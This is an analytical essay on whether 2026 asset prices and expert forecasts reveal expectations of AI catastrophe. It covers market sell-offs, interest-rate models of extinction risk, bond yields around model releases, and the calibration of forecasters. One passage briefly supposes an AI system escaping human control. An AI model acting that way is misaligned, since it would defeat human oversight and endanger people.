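When another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, the same as after DeepSeek. This time Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese AI company Zhipu lost 35.1%. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, so it threatened competitors more than chipmakers. Investors seem to have considered which companies would lose money rather than reacting from a general fear of AI. However, a renewed war with Iran and a wider drop in chip shares also affected prices that week.

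Coverage of AI's dangers isn't always bad for shares. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to examine four categories of AI risk, and found that their relationship with stock returns varied. Heavy coverage in the category the paper calls misinformation often meant that regulation was becoming clearer, which can reassure investors. None of the four categories was loss of control or human extinction.

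### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Stocks fell much further in autumn 2026 than in February. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 5.5%, five times as much as on the day after the memo. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

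*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) linked the fall to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Investors also wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. None of these concerns required a viral story about catastrophe. The Nasdaq had set its record the month after Coxon's warning about extinction went viral.

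Citrini's fictional crash also began from a peak in October 2026, so its timing looks right, but the fears were nearly opposite. In the scenario, AI succeeds so completely that workers can't afford to buy things, while Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue. In November, investors worried that AI would earn too little to justify its cost, and chipmakers were among the biggest losers. Citrini hadn't been betting on its own scenario either. In June, it was "medium-term bullish" on American shares (Citrini, 2026, *Macro Memo*), although the day before the November fall it warned that stocks were no longer cheap (Citrini, 2026, *State of the Themes*).

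Some professionals thought investors had become too pessimistic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's 2027 Outlook* (2026) reported that by November 17 the bank had given shares worldwide its most favorable rating. Morgan Stanley expected political limits on data centers to cause delays in some states but still forecast that the largest operators would spend about \$1.7 trillion in 2027. It said that a sudden end to that spending would prove it wrong.

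Prices had not recovered a month after the fall. Xinhua (2026), in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, reported the Nasdaq at 24,187 on December 4, slightly below its level of 24,315 on November 5. This is some evidence against an overreaction, but a month may be too short to tell, since software shares had not yet reached their lowest point a month after the Citrini memo.

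## Do asset prices show that investors expect catastrophe?

The falls in share prices during 2026 mostly reflected concerns about company profits, which can collapse without putting anyone in danger. Share prices would be hard to interpret even if investors feared extinction, because advanced AI could either kill everyone or make some companies enormously profitable. Some economists therefore look at long-term interest rates, which depend on how much people want to save for the future. These rates give no sign that investors as a group expect an AI catastrophe soon, but they could easily miss a moderate fear of one.

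### Why doom and boom should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people save so they can spend later, so they have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or become much richer. If either belief became common, people would save less and borrow more, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) would rise.

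Suppose a lender would normally lend without interest, but thinks humanity has a 3% chance of dying out within a year. A one-year loan of \$100 then has only a 97% chance of being repaid, so the lender will want about \$103 back.

A standard formula combines this effect with the others:

$$r = d + p + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

- r is the real interest rate.
- d is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year.
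- p is the yearly chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless.
- γ is aversion to risk, which in this model also measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.
- g is the expected yearly growth in what people consume.
- σ is their uncertainty about that growth, measured as a standard deviation.

The last term is negative because people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution.

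Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, expected growth is 1%, and uncertainty is small enough to ignore. If nobody fears extinction, the interest rate is 2%. If investors come to expect AI to raise growth to 4%, the rate rises to 5%. The rate also rises to 5% if they expect growth to stay at 1% but see a 3% yearly chance of extinction. An economist who saw only the interest rate couldn't tell which they expected. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues consider, AI raises growth to 30% a year and the interest rate reaches 31%.

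Even p combines opposite outcomes, because savings would be useless if everyone were dead or if AI made everything so plentiful that nobody needed money.

Unlike fear of extinction, fear of an economic collapse like the one in the Citrini memo should lower the rate on safe bonds, because people who expect to survive a depression have a strong reason to save for it.

| What investors come to expect | Change in the formula | Real interest rate |
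|---|---|---|
| Human extinction is more likely | p rises | Rises |
| AI may make money unnecessary | p rises | Rises |
| AI will speed up growth | g rises | Rises |
| AI will cause a long depression | g falls | Falls |
| Growth is harder to predict | σ rises | Falls |

### Does the theory work in practice?

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. On average, when forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in how rates changed.

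Some studies show how individuals respond when their own life expectancy changes, but there is no comparable evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People in these studies were reacting to a treatment or a diagnosis, and an investor who has read an alarming article about AI may not change their savings at all.

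The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings desirable new products, for example, people may still value extra money highly when they are richer, so they have as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues accept that a boom might then leave interest rates unchanged, but fear of extinction would still raise them.

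In the January 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would.

Interest rates have risen this decade, but apparently not because of AI. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would remain after temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But Christensen and Rudebusch found that the changes in three-day windows around AI news added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it.

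Real rates also rose during the 1990s productivity boom, starting from well above their current level, according to Matthew Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot. A March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had still not shown up in interest rates.

### How much fear would it take?

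The formula also shows that investors could fear extinction without noticeably changing interest rates. If they all believed that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, the yearly chance would be about 0.07%, and interest rates would rise by about 0.07 percentage points. That is far less than the one-point rise that Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain.

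If investors instead saw a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, interest rates would rise by about one percentage point. A 50% chance within four years would add about 16 points, an increase that would be obvious.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Investors' reactions to news about AI may be more informative than the level of interest rates, because many other things affect the level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines these reactions in American government bonds. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

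Yields, the yearly returns buyers get at a bond's current price, fell around these dates. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which track real interest rates more closely, fell too.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. When they looked at 15 trading days on either side of each release and corrected for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4%. With 30 days on either side it was 13%, which is not statistically significant.

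The declines were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress. For each release, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether users of the forecasting website Metaculus had moved their median date for the arrival of general AI. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved later.

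If investors were reacting to the speed of AI progress, yields should have risen around the 13 slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really disappointing. Forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. But nearly all of this difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters' probability soon exceeded 95% and could not rise much further.

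The result is also somewhat fragile, because leaving out two or three well-chosen releases makes it statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models. Unrelated news could also explain the decline, but the declines around the faster releases remained when Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

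### What the fall in yields would mean

If investors became more afraid of extinction whenever AI progress sped up, yields should have risen. The formula shows what a fall would mean instead. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the average release lowered the real interest rate that bond prices implied for loans starting ten years later by 0.098 percentage points. They found little sign that uncertainty about growth had changed. If impatience didn't change either, only two terms are left:

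$$\Delta r = \Delta p + \gamma\,\Delta g = -0.098$$

If γ is 2 and lower expected growth explains the whole fall, expected annual growth must have dropped by half of 0.098 points, or 0.049 points. If p, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, explains the whole fall, it must have dropped by the full 0.098 points. A mix of the two is also possible.

Neither explanation is easy to believe. For one of them to be true, good news about AI must have made investors less hopeful about growth, or persuaded them that extinction and unlimited wealth were both less likely than they had thought. The implied fall in p is also too large, at 2.93 percentage points over all 30 releases. To fall that far, p must have started at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least a 26% chance per decade. Hardly any investors can have believed that when ChatGPT came out.

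Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changes in p could be the whole explanation. Extinction would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one equally worthless. If investors came to fear it less, two such bonds maturing on the same day should therefore rise in price by the same percentage. But the ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities, so something else must also have changed, possibly expected inflation.

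### Other explanations

Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations, some of which allow yields to fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth.

Safe interest rates could fall even as AI speeds up growth if the gains are unequal. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Shareholders could become much richer while people who depend on wages become poorer. Workers who expect this want safe savings, and their demand for bonds pushes yields down.

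But an earlier model by Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, predicted the opposite. It also assumed that AI would take income from workers, but households that were richer when AI arrived would control more of it, so expecting AI raised interest rates substantially. Because the same economist got opposite results from different assumptions, a fall in yields is weak evidence of what investors believe.

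Demand for safe assets could also grow if wealthy households receive most of the gains from AI. These households save a larger share of their income, so total savings would rise and interest rates would fall. The economist Ricardo Caballero proposed a model of this kind. Unlike the first explanation, it doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth would make government debt safer, because tax revenue depends heavily on growth while much government spending does not. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, the government would lose \$572 billion in revenue over a decade but save only \$43 billion in mandatory spending. By their calculation, 0.1 points of extra growth would add \$1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, or about 4%.

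If this were the main reason for the fall, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. Investors may instead have become less worried that the government would reduce its debts through inflation, but that can't explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell as well.

Officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about AI's effect on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Governor Barr, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will invest more and households may save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair, has called AI "structurally disinflationary", which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply a lower rate.

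The results also depend on which models are included. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample covers companies whose leading models are closed, meaning outsiders can't download them. Daniel Björkegren built on their work and found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Perhaps investors think open models will do more for growth, or are more dangerous. Either belief would raise yields, so we can't tell from yields alone which one investors hold. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which were mostly developing open models, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

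### Do investors demand compensation for AI risk?

Comparing companies' shares could show whether investors worry about particular AI risks. Economists call a risk "priced" if shares more exposed to it earn systematically different returns. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* tested for this using four categories of *Wall Street Journal* coverage: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

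Only misinformation was reliably priced. Shares that tended to rise with unexpected increases in misinformation coverage earned about 0.5% a month more than those that tended to fall. But the biggest peaks in this category were mainly about AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act. The paper suggests that investors want extra returns for holding shares that do badly when regulation is unclear. If so, investors were more worried about regulation than misinformation.

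The proportion of *Journal* articles that dealt with AI risk rose about 25-fold between 2016 and 2025, from 0.31% to 7.70%. Even if asset prices didn't reflect this risk, investors may have been as concerned as the press, because a risk can be serious without being priced. If a data breach hurts one company, for example, investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many others, so they don't need extra returns for that risk.

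This method can't detect fear of extinction, because extinction would wipe out every company's shares equally. The category closest to loss of control, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems, also yielded no testable measure.

Stock returns seem to depend more on exposure to AI's growth than on exposure to most news about its risks. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the shares that moved most closely with growth in AI use earned 0.6% a week more than the least exposed shares. That would compound to about 37% a year, so an unusual boom probably explains much of the gap. The gap was about twice as large when they measured the use of closed models instead of open ones.

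### Can prices serve as a check on public alarm?

Markets are a limited check on public alarm because investors who misjudge the risk of extinction don't always lose money. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. People who take the danger seriously can spend more now, which benefits them if they are right, but they won't have any winnings to bet again.

This gives people who ignore the risk more influence over prices. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1% a year, and two investors have \$100,000 each. One ignores the danger and earns 2% a year after inflation. The other is worried and spends everything. Humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the next 20 years. If it does, the first investor will have about \$149,000 and the second will have nothing. Prices mostly reflect the opinions of people with money to invest, so they will reflect less worry about extinction over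 time, even if the worried investor was right about the risk.

A trader who expects other investors to become more afraid of extinction can profit before any catastrophe happens by betting against long-term bonds. If the yield on a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2% to 3%, its price falls by about 18%. The trader profits if fear pushes yields up, whether or not the fear is justified. If viral warnings can frighten investors, the trader might study what goes viral instead of how dangerous AI is. Bond prices could then contain the same distortion that critics see in public opinion.

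The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, shows how hard it is to infer investors' expectations from calm markets. Chow and colleagues cite a study of share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico, which concluded that investors saw very little risk that the crisis would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Those investors may have been right. But an investor who thought war was quite likely could still have kept their shares, reasoning that selling them would be little help in a nuclear war.

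Interest rates can still rule out some extreme claims about what investors believe. If most investors expected AI to kill everyone by 2030, they would be unlikely to lend to the government for 30 years at today's rates. But a 5% chance of extinction this century would change those rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so today's rates are no evidence that a 5% estimate is too high.

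## Are forecasts of AI risk too high or too low?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve, but nobody can show that they have also underestimated its danger. Careful people who have studied the danger give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100, and rewording the question can change the estimates by even more.

### What the current figures mean

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate was unusually clear because it specified both an outcome (human extinction) and a deadline (ten years). Many other well-known estimates leave out one or the other. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

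The table combines Axios' figures with figures for other researchers from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The last three rows are medians from the 2023 AI Impacts survey and the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
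| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | About 30 years |
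| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | Human extinction | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Human extinction | 2100 |

Amodei and Hubinger may not disagree, even though Amodei's figure is 25% and Hubinger's is 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Amodei of a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Billions of people could survive such a catastrophe. Williams's 70% is conditional, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks governments and companies will probably slow AI down.

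Even a single survey can lead to very different headlines, because a journalist could accurately report either the median or the mean. Among the 1,321 researchers who received the 2023 question, the median answer was 5%, but Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

A guess of 10% at least lets people see how much they disagree about AI risk, though some people think such numbers are worthless. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocked the habit of making up a number when a question is too complicated to think through. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability, apparently including himself, is "really just making a wild guess". But words are no better. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since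 joined its board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. He could have meant 2% or 40%.

### Forecasters' record on AI progress

The 2022 tournament is the best source on accuracy, because the same people forecast both extinction and events that researchers could check within a few years. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how the organizers then merged the groups so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other and revise their forecasts.

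By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the organization that ran the tournament, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
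| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that AI would do so well on all of them, and the experts' figures about one in 500. That would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the other three were certain to happen whenever AI won the gold medal, the ratio would be only 8.6 to 2.3, or less than four to one.

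Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. In both groups, individual members on average did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

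Forecasts made since then have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But he also reported that his own forecast was too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, yet AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

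Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a \$1 million prize, around 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

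The institute's panel, which started with 339 experts, also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters in a survey that began on April 20, when the published record was 1.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, close to what the panel had forecast for the end of the year. Superforecasters now expected eight-hour tasks by 2028 and experts by 2030, so the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group.

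Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were fairly close on most other tests but underestimated Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. When forecasters missed by a lot, they usually guessed too low.

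Progress in late 2026 suggests that people still underestimate how fast AI is improving. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anyone who had expected the test to stay hard for years would have been wrong within eight months, though this comparison doesn't score any actual forecasts.

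### Failed predictions and warnings

The most famous predictions about AI have a worse record and err in the opposite direction, by overestimating progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest ones. By September 2026, five had come due and four had failed. Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, a prediction of Olympiad gold, had come true.

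Five predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and a site that picks bold predictions will find many overconfident ones. News coverage also favors bold predictions. A reader who mostly sees claims by chief executives could reasonably conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, while anonymous surveys over the same period show people underestimating it. Todd also found that company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

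*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ends in human extinction in one of its two versions, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Most forecasts were too slow by a much larger margin, so the scenario was still one of the more accurate predictions of AI progress. The pace of the first year is weak evidence of whether the ending is plausible.

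Warnings of harm have failed too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, so the warning was not exactly wrong, but anyone who treated it as a forecast of serious harm overestimated the danger.

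None of the extinction estimates in the table has reached its deadline. Williams's will be the first, in 2029, and human survival to that date would be evidence against his estimate only if there had been no regulation or slowdown.

### Does faster AI mean more dangerous AI?

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimate of the danger, but by how much depends on the deadline. If only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe, the risk by some date T is:

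$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = P(\text{advanced AI by } T) \times P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid \text{advanced AI by } T)$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks that if advanced AI arrives by a given date, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by that date. (The numbers are invented.) After the surprises of 2026, the forecaster raises the probability that advanced AI arrives within ten years from 10% to 60%, and that it arrives by 2100 from 80% to 98%. The risk over the next ten years rises sixfold, from 1% to 6%, but the risk by 2100 rises only from 8% to 9.8%. People who already expected advanced AI this century have learned mainly that the danger may come sooner.

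Faster progress could also change the 10%. Companies and governments would have less time to prepare, especially if AI began to speed up its own development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. But better AI might help researchers find and fix dangerous behavior.

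In one case, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the link between capability and danger themselves. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that before 2030, but it already had by the time the study came out. So by their own reasoning, they had underestimated the current risk. They also thought that safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could reverse most of the increase.

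The institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament gives less support to the idea that better forecasters are more worried. If the participants who best predicted AI progress had also been the most worried, that would have been a good reason to raise estimates of the risk.

AI's capabilities can also improve much faster than its effects on the world grow. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed even though AI became good at reading scans. Slow adoption probably delays harms such as mass unemployment, but it would give less protection from an AI system that escaped human control, because such a system could act without anyone choosing to adopt it.

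### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can change people's estimates far more than any plausible news could. After the 2022 tournament, its organizers asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median was 2% when people answered with a percentage. It was about one in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "one in X" and were shown the odds of other rare events as examples.

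The first answer is about five times the superforecasters' median, and the second is about 1/100,000 of it. A researcher could therefore make the public appear to overestimate or underestimate AI risk, compared with superforecasters, by choosing the format.

Both formats can bias the answers. On a percentage scale, many people treat 1% as the smallest possible answer, so those who think extinction is very unlikely but possible give estimates that are too high. Examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes, push estimates too low by suggesting that extinction is similarly unlikely. The large difference between the two formats' results also suggests that most respondents had no settled probability before the researchers asked.

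AI researchers' answers also depend on wording. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5%, but 10% when the question specified that humans would fail to control AI. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the difference could be chance. But a specific cause can't be more likely than all causes combined, and people do make this mistake when added detail makes a story more convincing.

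The effect on researchers seems much smaller, though. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey for framing its questions in a way that encourages extreme answers. But in the survey's journal version, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

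Wording had a bigger effect on the same researchers' dates for advanced AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the date when machines could fully automate every occupation at 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend.

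Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast is about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest would choose something slower would answer 23%, but would think rapid progress very unlikely.

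### Should a forecast drift?

A rational forecast can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. The current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$p_{\text{now}} = E[p_{\text{later}}]$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% and thinks there is a 10% chance of a discovery next year that would raise the estimate to 20%. A year without the discovery must lower the estimate to about 3.3%, because 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% is 5%. If the forecaster instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the estimate will rise to 20%, the current estimate must be at least 10%.

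The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined his own fears about AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*. In 2021 he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised this to over 10%. He noticed that new AI systems alarmed him even when he had expected something like them. He argued that people who expect to see very advanced AI, and think it would terrify them up close, should be worried now.

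This is correct if the future self will know more. But people can also predict that alarming headlines will frighten them, and that fear is no reason to raise an estimate today. Someone who expects to put the risk at 20% after a month of viral warnings should ask how much of the increase would come from new facts. Carlsmith's argument is about the facts, although his example of being alarmed by things he had already expected shows how hard it is to separate new facts from fear.

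The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) developed a more general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measured how much a forecast moves by squaring each change and adding up the results, and they measured its uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They proved that, on average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty:

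$$E\left[\sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

A forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty reduces uncertainty by 0.25. If it goes 50%, 80%, 40%, 80%, 40%, 100%, the total movement is 0.93, nearly four times the right amount, which suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news. If it rises by five points a month for ten months, the movement is 0.025, a tenth of the right amount, which suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly. A single forecast could fail the test by bad luck, so the test needs many forecasts.

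Either test is hard to run on AI extinction. The AI Impacts median did not drift between 2022 and 2023, but mostly different people answered each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more promising because it keeps asking the same people. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time, but one revision is far too few for a test.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive offer a longer record. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' 2016 survey put a similar milestone at about 2061, its 2022 survey at 2060 and its 2023 survey at 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* highlights the last of these changes, a 13-year shift to an earlier date. AI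 Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* described the results of the next survey, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The forecast dates haven't drifted steadily, since the first AI Impacts survey gave a later date than Müller and Bostrom's. The surveys also asked different people different questions. A median date should move later when nothing happens, because each passing year rules out the earliest possibilities. The jump after ChatGPT was sudden, as you would expect from a rational response to surprising news.

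Metaculus forecasts give mixed results. Around the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, the median date for general AI moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times. If both directions were equally likely, 17 or more early moves would happen about 29% of the time, so the count is no evidence of drift. But the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose on average around both kinds of release, by about 29 percentage points in total. Forecasters may have kept reacting too slowly, or they may have reacted correctly to a few large surprises in 2022 and 2023.

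Many experts say they keep underestimating how fast AI will progress. Stephanie Chan, one of the 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that rapid progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, many of the national security experts surveyed said they had revised their predictions in recent months. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that some experts now thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

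If Chan is right about herself, she could improve her forecasts by expecting faster progress than seems reasonable to her. But people who weren't surprised by progress have less reason to say so. Hindsight also exaggerates drift, because forecasts of anything that happened will have risen toward 100%, even if every forecaster was rational. A fair test would also include technologies that disappointed people, such as green hydrogen. The evidence of drift is fairly good for AI capabilities and almost absent for extinction.

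### Who answers, and who enters the field

People who work on AI safety tend to give high estimates of the risk partly because worry led them to the field. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he was very worried about extinction. Anyone who later polls AI safety researchers will include Tsimerman but not the mathematicians who considered the risk and continued doing mathematics.

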